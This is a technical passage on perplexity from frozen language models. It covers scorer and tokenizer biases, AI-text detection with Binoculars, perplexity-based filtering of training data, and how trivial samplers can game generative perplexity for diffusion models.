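Models also tend to give higher probability to text from related models. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models as detectors of text from the largest OPT model in their study. That model itself reached an AUC of 0.91, other OPT models 0.87 to 0.89, the smallest GPT-Neo 0.86, and a GPT-2 model of the same size as that GPT-Neo 0.84. GPT-Neo and OPT share much of their training data, while GPT-2 was trained on a different collection. These differences hardly matter for detection, but they could change the result of a close comparison between two generators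 if one is related to the scorer. It is safer to use a scorer unrelated to the generators, or to repeat the comparison with a scorer from another family.

The reference can introduce the same bias. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o had written all the reference reviews, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

### Tokenizers and bytes

Tokenizers differ in how finely they cut text. Taylor and McCoy, who compared open models on WikiText-2, counted 288,768 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer and 328,704 with Mixtral's. If two models give the whole text the same total surprisal, the one with more tokens has less surprisal per token and therefore a lower perplexity. To convert, spread model B's total surprisal over the number of tokens that model A's tokenizer produces:

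$$\mathrm{PPL}_{B \to A} = \mathrm{PPL}_B^{\,n_B / n_A}.$$

Mixtral 8x7B's raw perplexity of 4.10 converts to about 4.99 ($4.10^{1.138}$), and Gemma 3 27B's 4.74 converts to 4.90. Mixtral therefore looks better than Gemma on raw perplexity but slightly worse after conversion.

Another solution is to divide by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text. If a text has $n$ tokens and $B$ bytes, then

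$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total surprisal}}{B} = \frac{n}{B} \times \log_2 \mathrm{PPL}.$$

In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), 8,192 bytes of English correspond to 1,732 tokens, or 4.73 bytes per token. A per-token perplexity of 16 is 4 bits per token, which at that rate is about 0.85 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) reports perplexity per byte, which here would be $16^{1/4.73}$, or about 1.80.

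The choice of unit matters even with a single scorer, because a tokenizer splits some texts into smaller pieces than others. Suppose it splits a rare surname into four tokens with surprisals of 13, 1, 1 and 1 bits. The name totals 16 bits but averages only 4 bits per token, no more than the ferry sentence. Oh and Schuler avoided this problem by summing the surprisals of each word's tokens. Dividing by bytes introduces a different bias, because a Thai character takes three bytes in UTF-8 and an English letter takes one, so the same total surprisal can give a much lower figure per byte in Thai.

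Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. They took untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens the same probability, so that each token has a surprisal of $\log_2 V$ bits. A larger vocabulary raises this figure but also reduces the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The tokenizer affects the score even without training because the usual tokenizers make single tokens out of common strings, so common text takes fewer tokens and gets fewer bits per byte.

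They also prove that a measure cannot give all untrained models the same score if it depends only on the probabilities of texts and gives its best score only to the true distribution. Untrained models with different tokenizers generally assign different probabilities to the same text, so such a measure has to distinguish between them.

This head start is a problem when comparing scorers, but not when comparing texts under one frozen scorer. Lower bits per byte also doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models with the same layers, trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and performance on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. If bits per byte predicted performance well, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

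### Context window

A text longer than the scorer's context window should be split into overlapping pieces, as in the GPT-2 Large example. Tokens repeated from the previous piece serve only as context, and the calculation counts only the surprisal of the new tokens. Moving the window one token at a time would give the most context, but it takes a separate pass for every token. Oh and Schuler overlapped their windows by half.

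The first token has nothing before it, so one can either put a special start token in front or leave the first token out of the score, as Hugging Face's example code does. Leaving out the first word's score raises the ferry sentence's average from 4 to 17/4 = 4.25 bits per token, and its perplexity from 16 to about 19. In a long document the difference is negligible. The next few tokens also have little context. *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses different models' perplexities on the question to put their scores on a common scale, excludes up to five tokens at the start because their values are often high.

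Too much context can also be a problem. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) examined people reading a passage for the second time. When the model's context included the first reading, surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times, probably because the model could copy the earlier text. Candidate answers to the same question should therefore be scored in separate context windows. Otherwise, later answers will seem less surprising merely because they repeat earlier ones.

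### The prompt, and what to do without it

Any text placed before the candidate changes its probability, as the fog sentence did for the ferry sentence. The scorer might receive the question, a reference, instructions or nothing, and each choice gives a different score. Part of the effect concerns only the form of the answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprisal of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into three parts, which are the surprisal of giving any of the listed options, of choosing the right one, and of its exact wording. In 49 trained models, differences between tokenizers mostly affected the first part, which does not depend on whether the choice is correct. A prompt that makes the expected format clear should reduce that part.

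The prompt behind a text is often unknown, and scoring the text without it can raise the perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this "the capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but scored alone it has high perplexity because capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear together, so it looks as if a person wrote it.

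Their method, Binoculars, divides the text's surprisal by the surprisal one would expect from a machine at the same positions:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_i \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log q(v \mid x_{<i})}.$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$, and $p$ and $q$ are two closely related models that share a tokenizer. The numerator is the surprisal of the actual text under $q$. The denominator adds up the cross-entropy at each position, which is the average surprisal under $q$ of a next token drawn from $p$.

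An odd subject makes the next word harder to predict, so it raises both the actual and the expected surprisal. Suppose a machine text on an ordinary subject averages 2 bits per token where 2.5 are expected, a ratio of 0.8. The capybara text might average 4 bits where 5 are expected, which is also a ratio of 0.8. A human text on an ordinary subject might average 2.5 bits where 2.5 are expected, a ratio of 1. By average surprisal alone, the capybara text would look the most human of the three.

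The real capybara text scored 0.73 with two versions of Falcon-7B, an open model, which is below the 0.901 threshold that separates machine text from human text. Binoculars detected over 90% of machine texts across many kinds of document, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts. It remains a common baseline, and *SPADE* (2026) runs it with three pairs of models.

The ratio corrects for a missing prompt but does not measure information. Random tokens scored about 1.35 on average, while human writing scored about 1. The US Constitution scored 0.76, low enough to look machine-written, because language models have largely memorised it. Small details of the calculation also vary. *CrisisFake* (2026) notes that the code it used averages the denominator over all positions, including special tokens, but the numerator only over the scored positions.

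### Length

Suppose a generator gives a 20-token answer that averages 3 bits of surprisal per token. It could add 40 tokens of predictable filler at 0.5 bits each, or 10 random tokens at 15.6 bits each.

| Text | Tokens | Total surprisal (bits) | Mean (bits per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 20 | 60 | 3 | 8 |
| Answer with filler | 60 | 80 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Answer with random tokens | 30 | 216 | 7.2 | 147 |

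The filler raises total surprisal and lowers perplexity, so rewarding either high total surprisal or low perplexity encourages padding. Rewarding high mean surprisal discourages the filler but encourages the random tokens. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens does not help. If every token in the answer and the filler has 4.5 bytes, the filler lowers surprisal from 0.67 to 0.30 bits per byte, much as it lowers the mean per token.

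A reward for low total surprisal has the opposite fault, because it favours short answers. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's tests on multiple-choice questions, untrained models always chose the option with the fewest tokens. The standard evaluation software therefore reports two accuracies, one based on each option's total log-probability and one based on its log-probability per character.

Computing the probability of a fixed reference given the candidate, as Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues did, keeps the number of scored tokens the same even if the generator pads the candidate. Padding can still affect the score by changing the scorer's context. When the candidate's own probability is needed, one can compare candidates of similar length or cut them all to the same length.

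All of these scores are unreliable for very short texts, because a few tokens dominate the average. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' experiments, detection improved with length up to about 75 to 100 tokens and only slightly after that.

### Settings to report

Anyone who publishes scores from a frozen model should state:

- the exact model and version, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, and the numerical precision of its weights
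- the training cutoff and main languages, if known, and whether the training data might include the scored texts
- any relation between the scorer and the generators, and the results from a second scorer if there is one
- the tokenizer, with the number of tokens and bytes in the scored texts, so that others can convert the figures
- the window length, the overlap, and the treatment of the first token and any special tokens
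- the full prompt, any rewriting of the texts beforehand, and which tokens count towards the score
- whether the score is a total or an average per token, word or byte, and whether it is in bits or nats

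## Filtering training data by perplexity

Developers of language models can collect far more web text than they can train on, and much of it is spam, menus or fragments of broken pages. There is too much to check by hand, but they can use a small frozen language model to compute the perplexity of every page and keep only the pages in a chosen range.

### The procedure

1. Cut the corpus into documents, or into pieces of equal length, and compute the perplexity of each one under the scorer.
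2. Sort them by perplexity.
3. Keep a fixed share from the low end, the middle or the high end. To keep the middle 30%, for example, discard everything below the 35th percentile and above the 65th.
4. Train a new model on the text that remains.
5. Train another model on a random subset of the same size, and compare the two.

A scorer trained to filter a corpus should be trained on a separate part of it, as in *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2025), because a model gives lower perplexity to text it has already seen. The filtered data should also be compared with a random subset of the same size, because training on less text can itself change the result. In *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), some models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on random subsets of a web corpus did better than the model trained on all of it.

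### What collects at each end

The texts with the lowest perplexity are licence terms, cookie notices and repetitive pages, which also compress unusually well. Marion and colleagues show nine samples of web text ranked by their largest scoring model. Three of them, apparently those with the lowest perplexity, come from websites' terms of service.

The text with the highest perplexity includes strings of symbols, wrongly decoded characters, lists of search keywords and languages the scorer was barely trained on. It also includes some good but unusual writing. Some developers also apply a perplexity threshold to chatbot prompts, which catches garbled attack strings but not fluently written attacks.

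The best perplexity range to keep depends on which kinds of text score lowest and highest in the corpus. Suppose a scorer ranks 100 pages of a raw web crawl from lowest to highest perplexity, and the first 20 are boilerplate, the next 50 readable prose and the last 30 garbled text. The best half to keep is then near the middle. If deduplication has already removed most of the boilerplate, the prose starts near the bottom of the ranking, and the low end is the better choice. In a collection of edited books and papers, the lowest-scoring pages may be copyright pages and the highest-scoring the most demanding prose, so the high end may be better.

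The scorer's training data also affects how it ranks pages. If the scorer was trained on Wikipedia, low perplexity means that a page resembles an encyclopedia. A scorer trained on raw web pages gives very low perplexity to cookie notices, because its training data contains many of them.

### Experiments with a single scorer

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes an early perplexity filter built at Facebook for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The software first deletes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, and sorts the pages by language. It then scores each page with a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia in the same language. A 5-gram model estimates a token's probability from counts of how often it followed the previous four tokens. It is much cruder than GPT-2 but runs quickly on ordinary processors. Finally, the software divides each language's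 pages into three equal parts by perplexity.

Wenzek and colleagues tested each third of the pages by training word vectors on it and using them to solve analogies. Word vectors represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. In English, the scores were 77.9 for the third with the lowest perplexity, 74.2 for the middle third and 62.0 for the highest. In Polish, they were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. Most of the benefit in English came from avoiding the worst third. That third contained keyword lists, but also chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues therefore labelled the pages and did not use the score to delete any.

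Marion and colleagues compared text of low, middle and high perplexity more systematically. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already passed rule-based filters, split them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and computed each sequence's perplexity using models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on the 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of sequences with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, and measured the new models' perplexity on other text from the same crawl.

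Training on the lowest-perplexity text produced the worst models, especially when a large model did the scoring. The best results came from text in the middle of the range, as scored by the 52-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on everything, keeping the middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97%, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Random subsets did worse at every size. The improvements are tiny, but they mean that 70% of the distinct text was unnecessary for this model.

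The quality of the scorer also mattered. The best model trained on data selected by the 52-billion-parameter scorer had a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one trained on data selected by a 124-million-parameter scorer. Among small scorers, one trained on Wikipedia did slightly better than one trained on Common Crawl. A scorer stopped about halfway through training worked about as well as a finished one, but one stopped after 14% of its training data did not. Lower test perplexity did not clearly lead to better results on other tasks. When the models were fine-tuned on six language-understanding tasks, no selection method was best on all of them, and even random subsets helped on some.

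Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, got good results by training on low-perplexity text. They scored two collections of English web text, C4 and the noisier OSCAR, with a 5-gram model trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity. The table gives the trained models' average scores on 19 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The scores for models trained on all the data are means over five training runs, with standard errors.

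| Corpus | Model parameters | All data | Lowest-perplexity 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 21.0 |
| C4 | 4.2 billion | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 25.3 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |

On C4, filtering helped only the larger model. The retained quarter contained 44 billion tokens, so the larger model made almost two passes over it. Two passes over a random sample of about the same size averaged 22.3, so the improvement came from the selection, not the repetition. The difference between the two model sizes is less certain, because each size had only one filtered run and the larger model's results varied a good deal between runs.

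Some losses also don't show up in the averages. Filtering lowered the score on PiQA, a test of practical everyday knowledge, in all four comparisons, though the drop was clear only for the smaller models. On C4, the smaller model's score fell from 47.9 to 43.4. A filter that selects encyclopedia-like text may discard much of the how-to writing that helps with such questions. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend filtering mainly for noisy collections.

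The two 2023 studies evaluated their models differently, so their findings on low-perplexity text may not conflict. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that models trained on filtered text have a higher loss on unfiltered test text simply because it resembles their training data less, so they compared their models on tasks. Marion and colleagues mostly used perplexity on ordinary web text, which puts models trained on any narrow selection at a disadvantage. The studies also used very different models to score the text. A 5-gram model of Wikipedia is much less likely than a large web-trained model to rank terms of service as the most predictable text.

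Ankner and colleagues tested whether a 125-million-parameter scorer could select training data for a much larger model. Training on the selected data improved a 3-billion-parameter model's average task performance by up to 2.04 points. The larger model also needed up to about 31% fewer training steps to match the baseline trained on unfiltered data. Bigger scorers may still select better data, but a 52-billion-parameter scorer needs about 400 times as much computation per token as a 125-million-parameter one.

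*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) also used a scorer with 125 million parameters. A model of the same size trained on the full C4 sample had a perplexity of 90.2 on a separate benchmark. When 40% of the sample was removed, the model's perplexity was 84.2 with perplexity pruning and 93.7 with random pruning. Randomly removing only 30% gave a worse result, 99.9, which suggests that single runs can differ by several points by chance. Perplexity pruning still led to lower perplexity than random pruning at all four pruning levels, so the finding that it works better is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

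### Using the difference between two scores

A single perplexity cannot distinguish a difficult page from a broken one. One remedy is to score each page with two models of different sizes and keep the pages on which the larger one does much better. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, compute

$$d(x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{small}}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{large}}(x)} = 2^{\,\bar{s}_{\text{small}}(x) - \bar{s}_{\text{large}}(x)},$$

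where $\bar{s}$ is the average surprisal per token in bits. The idea is that good text contains patterns that a larger model can learn and a smaller one cannot. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Text | Small model (bits per token) | Large model (bits per token) | Ratio $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| Well-written article | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| Random tokens | 15.7 | 15.7 | 1.00 |

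Both kinds of worthless text get a ratio close to 1, although their perplexities are at opposite ends of the range. Epiplexity has the same property, but this ratio needs only two frozen models and works on a single page.

Li and colleagues justify the ratio with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. Earlier work had found that with better data, a larger share of any extra compute should go to model size. Li and colleagues prove that, under the formula, data with this property also makes loss fall more steeply as models grow, which raises the ratio. The proof varies one exponent and holds the formula's other constants fixed. Those constants also depend on the data, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

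They used the GPT-2 models with 124 million and 774 million parameters to select 70% of a web corpus, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of the selection. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests was 51.3%, compared with 50.7% when a classifier trained to recognise high-quality text selected the data, 50.2% when they kept the middle 70% by perplexity, and 48.2% for a random selection. Selecting by the ratio also made the corpus more varied than a random sample, while perplexity filtering made it less varied, as measured by how similar the documents are in meaning.

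The two models need to differ enough in size. Replacing the larger one with a 335-million-parameter model reduced accuracy to 50.3%, and replacing the smaller one reduced it to 50.0%. A high ratio also may not always mean quality. Oh and Schuler's work on reading times showed that larger models have much lower surprisal on names, so a page full of names could get a high ratio merely because the larger model has memorised more of them.

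Another ratio uses one scorer twice. The *instruction-following difficulty* score, or IFD, applies to the pairs of instructions and answers that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. It divides the perplexity of the answer $y$ after the instruction $x$ by the perplexity of the answer alone:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = 2^{-\mathrm{pmi}(x;\,y)/n},$$

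where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the fog sentence were the instruction and the ferry sentence the answer, the score would be 4.6/16, or about 0.29. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the answer less likely, which suggests that the two don't belong together, so the usual rule discards those pairs. It then keeps the pairs with the highest scores below 1, on the theory that a model has most to learn from answers that the instruction alone does not make easy to predict.

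In 2024, Ming Li, Yong Zhang and colleagues showed that a very small scorer is good enough for this. Their method, Superfiltering, uses GPT-2 to select training pairs for the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. The answers in those pairs came from OpenAI models much larger than GPT-2. GPT-2 and Llama 2 ranked the pairs in similar orders. A language model asked to compare answers preferred models trained on the 5% to 15% of pairs that GPT-2 selected to models trained on all of them.

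The formula shows that this method selects answers with *low* but positive PMI per token. A polite paragraph that would fit any question has a PMI near zero and an IFD just below 1, so it would rank near the top. The method therefore depends on the answers already being reasonably good, as they usually are when a capable model wrote them. On a raw collection of questions and replies, it could select the least relevant replies.

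*Perplexity correlations*, which Tristan Thrush, Christopher Potts and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, extend the comparison to many models. The method keeps a website if the public models that predict its text best also do best on a chosen benchmark. It needs no new training, because the models and their benchmark results already exist, but it selects data for that benchmark rather than for general quality.

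### Replacing the scorer with word counts

Scoring a web crawl takes a long time even with a small model. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) filter without a model. They divide each token's count in the corpus by the total number of tokens to get its *prior*, its probability without any context. For each document, they compute the mean of the logarithms of its tokens' priors and the standard deviation of the priors themselves. They discard documents for which either value is far from the median.

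The mean is the negative of the document's average surprisal under a model that ignores context. It is very high for a page of line breaks and very low for a page in a rare script. The standard deviation depends mostly on a few very common words such as "the" and "is". A list of nouns contains none of them, so its standard deviation is unusually low even if its mean is normal. Ordinary prose in a given language has a fairly stable mix of common grammatical words and rarer content words, so both values stay near the median.

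Seo and colleagues tested the method on 6 billion tokens of Dolma, an open training corpus of mostly web pages, with some code, papers and books. With each method, they kept half of the text and trained models with 137 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Scores are averages over 20 benchmarks, where 0 again means random guessing.

| Selection method | Filtering time | Average, 137 million parameters | Average, 1.5 billion parameters | Symbolic problems, 1.5 billion parameters |
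|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 4.96 | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| Middle half by perplexity | 216 GPU-hours | 5.26 | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Token priors | 15 minutes | 6.65 | 9.20 | 11.13 |

Training the scorer took 160 of the 216 GPU-hours, so a ready-made scorer would have needed only 56. That is still far more computation than the token-prior filter's 15 minutes on ordinary processors. All of these models were weak, and a difference of one point between scores below 10 is not strong evidence that token priors are better. The result does show that a filter with no language model can match a perplexity filter in this setting. When each method marked 10% of the documents as outliers, nearly half of the perplexity outliers were also outliers by mean prior.

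Both filters did worse than random selection on symbolic problems, which include mathematics and algorithms, and the perplexity filter did much worse. Code and mathematics are a small part of Dolma and look unusual beside ordinary prose, so a filter that removes outliers removes some of both. Minority languages can be removed for the same reason. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the mean prior marked nearly all of it as noise. At 20%, the Chinese text was no more likely than other text to count as an outlier. They see the removal of very small amounts as an advantage, because a model cannot learn a language from a few pages. But a developer who wants to keep a small specialist collection should filter it separately.

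Neither statistic depends on token order, so a page with its words shuffled would pass this filter as easily as the original. A language model would give the shuffled page a much higher perplexity.

### Whether to filter at all

Large models may be able to learn from shuffled pages anyway. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied training when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five common filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for more and more steps, repeating the text as necessary, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

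With little compute, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five filters after enough training, and this happened sooner for larger models. None of the five filters uses perplexity, so the experiment doesn't test the methods above directly. But a perplexity filter also discards text, and a model that has already made many passes over the remaining text stands to benefit most from the discarded text.

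Mohri and colleagues then added junk text to the training data. Random strings of letters harmed the smallest models and made little difference to larger ones. Adding pages with shuffled words even helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, though not when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". A large model may have enough capacity to learn from the shuffled pages without disrupting what it learns from ordinary text.

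The amount of training needed before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a corpus of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters. With 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten passes, or 100 training tokens per parameter. The models in Muennighoff and colleagues' filtering experiments were trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter and started with larger corpora, so it is unsurprising that filtering helped them. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the main constraint.

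They also expect fluent false statements to do harm at any scale. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Such text may be fairly rare, since in a small search of Common Crawl, documents that supported the right answers to astronomy questions outnumbered those that contradicted them by about 14 to 1. A perplexity filter would seldom remove false statements like these, because one wrong name that adds 10 bits to a page of 500 tokens raises the average surprisal by only 0.02 bits per token.

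## Judging generated text by its perplexity

Developers use perplexity to filter web pages before training, and researchers use it after training to compare systems. Each system generates texts, and a separate frozen model scores them. The resulting score, called generative perplexity, has become the usual measure of quality for diffusion language models. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) showed that a short program containing no trained model can match or beat these models' scores by cycling through a list of common tokens.

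### Why diffusion models need an outside scorer

Most language models write one token after another, so the chain rule gives the exact probability of a text. A diffusion language model starts from a text in which every token is masked or random, and revises many positions at once over multiple steps. It could reach the same text through an enormous number of different sequences of revisions, and nobody can compute the text's probability because it is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences.

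Researchers can compute a lower bound on the log-probability, but *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) points out that the gap between the bound and the true value varies by type of model and generally can't be calculated. A model with a bound of −3,050 nats may therefore be better than one with a bound of −3,000. This makes the older use of perplexity, comparing models on the same human text, unreliable here.

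Scoring samples avoids the problem because the model only has to generate text. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample texts from the model, retokenize them with GPT-2's tokenizer, and compute their perplexity under GPT-2 Large.

GPT-2 Large became the standard scorer because of its training data. Academic groups typically train diffusion models of about 150 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText is an imitation of WebText, the unpublished collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. GPT-2 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the distribution that these diffusion models are trained to match, as Pynadath and colleagues argue.

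The argument is much weaker for LM1B, another common dataset, which consists of about a billion tokens of news. Its compilers shuffled the sentences, so neighbouring sentences are unrelated. Under GPT-2 Large, real text has a perplexity of 17.1 in OpenWebText and 56.9 in LM1B.

Users of the measure knew early on that it could mislead. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023), which introduced the diffusion model SEDD, used generative perplexity because it was simple and common, but warned that people could "hack" it by changing how a model samples. The easiest way is to change the *temperature*, a number that divides the model's raw outputs before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. The SEDD paper therefore compared models without changing the temperature.

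### The best score goes to a single text

The reason temperature matters so much is the cross-entropy identity from the first section. Let $G$ be the generator's distribution over texts of $L$ tokens and $R$ the scorer's. Franca and Tong write the logarithm of generative perplexity, times length, as

$$L \ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[-\ln R(x)\right] = H(G) + D(G \,\|\, R).$$

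The average log-perplexity of generated text is the sum of the generator's entropy and a measure of how far the generator is from the scorer. The entropy is large when the generator writes many different texts, so treating lower perplexity as better penalises variety.

It takes three steps to find the generator with the best possible score:

1. The average surprisal is $\sum_x G(x)\,(-\ln R(x))$, a weighted average of the surprisals of all possible texts, with the generator's probabilities as weights.
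2. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term. That term is $-\ln R(x^\star)$, where $x^\star$ is the scorer's single most likely text.
3. The average reaches this minimum only if all the weight is on $x^\star$ (or on texts that tie with it). The best score therefore goes to a generator that writes $x^\star$ every time.

A generator that copied the scorer's distribution exactly would have zero divergence from it, but would still score worse than one that always produced the scorer's most likely text. Its score would be the scorer's entropy, which is the average surprisal and therefore higher than the minimum.

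The six continuations of "The ferry is" from the first section show this effect. The scorer gives "here" a probability of 1/2, and the entropy of its distribution is 1.94 bits. A generator that copies this distribution has a generative perplexity of $2^{1.94}$, or about 3.8. A generator that always writes "here" has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 1 bit, so its perplexity is 2. A generator that uses each strategy half the time gets about 2.8. The average surprisal is linear in the mixing weights, so any shift towards always writing "here" improves the score.

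Small reductions in a generator's entropy are enough to change its ranking by generative perplexity. If the divergence stays fixed, lowering the entropy by 0.3 nats per token multiplies generative perplexity by $e^{-0.3}$, a drop of 26%. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at several temperatures between 0.875 and 1. The models' ranking depended on the temperatures chosen, although none of the settings produced obviously degenerate text.

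The sampling code can produce a similar effect. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports results for a sampling procedure that ignored all tokens below a cutoff probability. With a tiny cutoff, generative perplexity was around 90, in line with other small models. As the cutoff rose, perplexity fell to suspiciously low values and the samples became repetitive. Gemma 2 9B, a much stronger scorer than GPT-2 Large, also assigned low perplexity to some of this text, so a larger scorer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

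### Four samplers without a model

Franca and Tong built four samplers that need no training and whose output is incoherent by design:

- *Periodic* lists the commonest tokens in a fixed order and starts again when it reaches the end of the list, so it always produces the same text.
- *Mirror* draws random common tokens for the first half of a text and copies them into the second half.
- *Phrase bank* strings together short stock phrases at random.
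- *Top-k IID* draws every token independently from the *k* commonest.

The scores cover 1,024 texts from each sampler, with 1,024 tokens per text for OpenWebText and 128 for LM1B. The table includes the trained model with the lowest generative perplexity on each dataset. Unigram entropy, in nats, measures how varied a text's tokens are.

| Source of text | OpenWebText: perplexity | OpenWebText: unigram entropy | LM1B: perplexity | LM1B: unigram entropy |
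|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 56.9 | 4.33 |
| Best-scoring trained model | 19.3 (CoBit-M) | 5.39 | 72.1 (FMLM) | 4.19 |
| Periodic (400 and 64 tokens) | 19.6 | 5.93 | 29.4 | 4.16 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 62.0 | 3.84 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 79.4 | 4.04 |
| Top-k IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 75.0 | 2.99 |

On OpenWebText, Periodic beat Plaid, a trained diffusion model that scored 20.7, and lost only to CoBit-M. On LM1B, Periodic scored far better than real text. Even Top-k IID, which produces incoherent strings of "the", "of" and commas, scored better on OpenWebText than MDLM and SEDD, which each scored about 110.

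Periodic gets a low perplexity because GPT-2 can copy from its context. The first pass through the list is hard to predict, but GPT-2 predicts later passes almost perfectly. The text runs through the list two and a half times, which is enough repetition to bring the overall perplexity down to 19.6. If repeated tokens added no loss at all, the first 400 tokens would have to average about 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of around 2,000, to produce that overall figure.

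Franca and Tong tried many list lengths, and the result held for a range of them. On OpenWebText, these lists scored between 4.73 and 7.14, with unigram entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 nats, the same range as the trained models.

### Why the usual entropy check misses this

Researchers have long known that repetitive text gets low perplexity, so they usually report unigram entropy as well. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) follows this practice. For each text $x$, one computes the share $\hat{p}_x(v)$ of its tokens that are $v$, takes the entropy of these shares, and averages over texts:

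$$H_{\text{uni}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[-\sum_v \hat{p}_x(v) \ln \hat{p}_x(v)\right].$$

A text that repeats one sentence forty times has low unigram entropy because it contains few distinct tokens. But unigram entropy doesn't depend on token order, and it is computed for each text separately. The Periodic sampler's LM1B text contains each of its 64 tokens exactly twice, so its unigram entropy is $\ln 64 = 4.16$ nats. This is within the range of the trained models and close to the 4.33 of real news, even though the sampler always produces the same text.

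*Position-wise entropy* compares texts with each other. For each position $t$, one counts how often each token appears there across all the texts, and then averages the entropies of these distributions $p_t$:

$$H_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} H(p_t).$$

In Periodic's output, any given position has the same token in every text, so the position-wise entropy $H_{\text{pos}}$ is zero. Franca and Tong use this to partially correct generative perplexity. They divide it by $\exp(H_{\text{pos}})$, which leaves Periodic's score at 19.6 and lowers the scores of generators whose texts differ from one another.

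Mirror still gets past the correction. At each position, it is as random as a sampler that draws every token independently from the same list, so its position-wise entropy is the same. Its true entropy is half as large, because the first half of each text determines the second. In general, the true entropy satisfies

$$H(G) = L\,H_{\text{pos}} - \mathrm{TC},$$

where $\mathrm{TC}$, the total correlation, measures how much the positions depend on each other. Dividing by $\exp(H_{\text{pos}})$ therefore subtracts too much whenever the positions are related, and it rewards any generator that adds needless dependence. Mirror's corrected score was better than that of every trained diffusion model.

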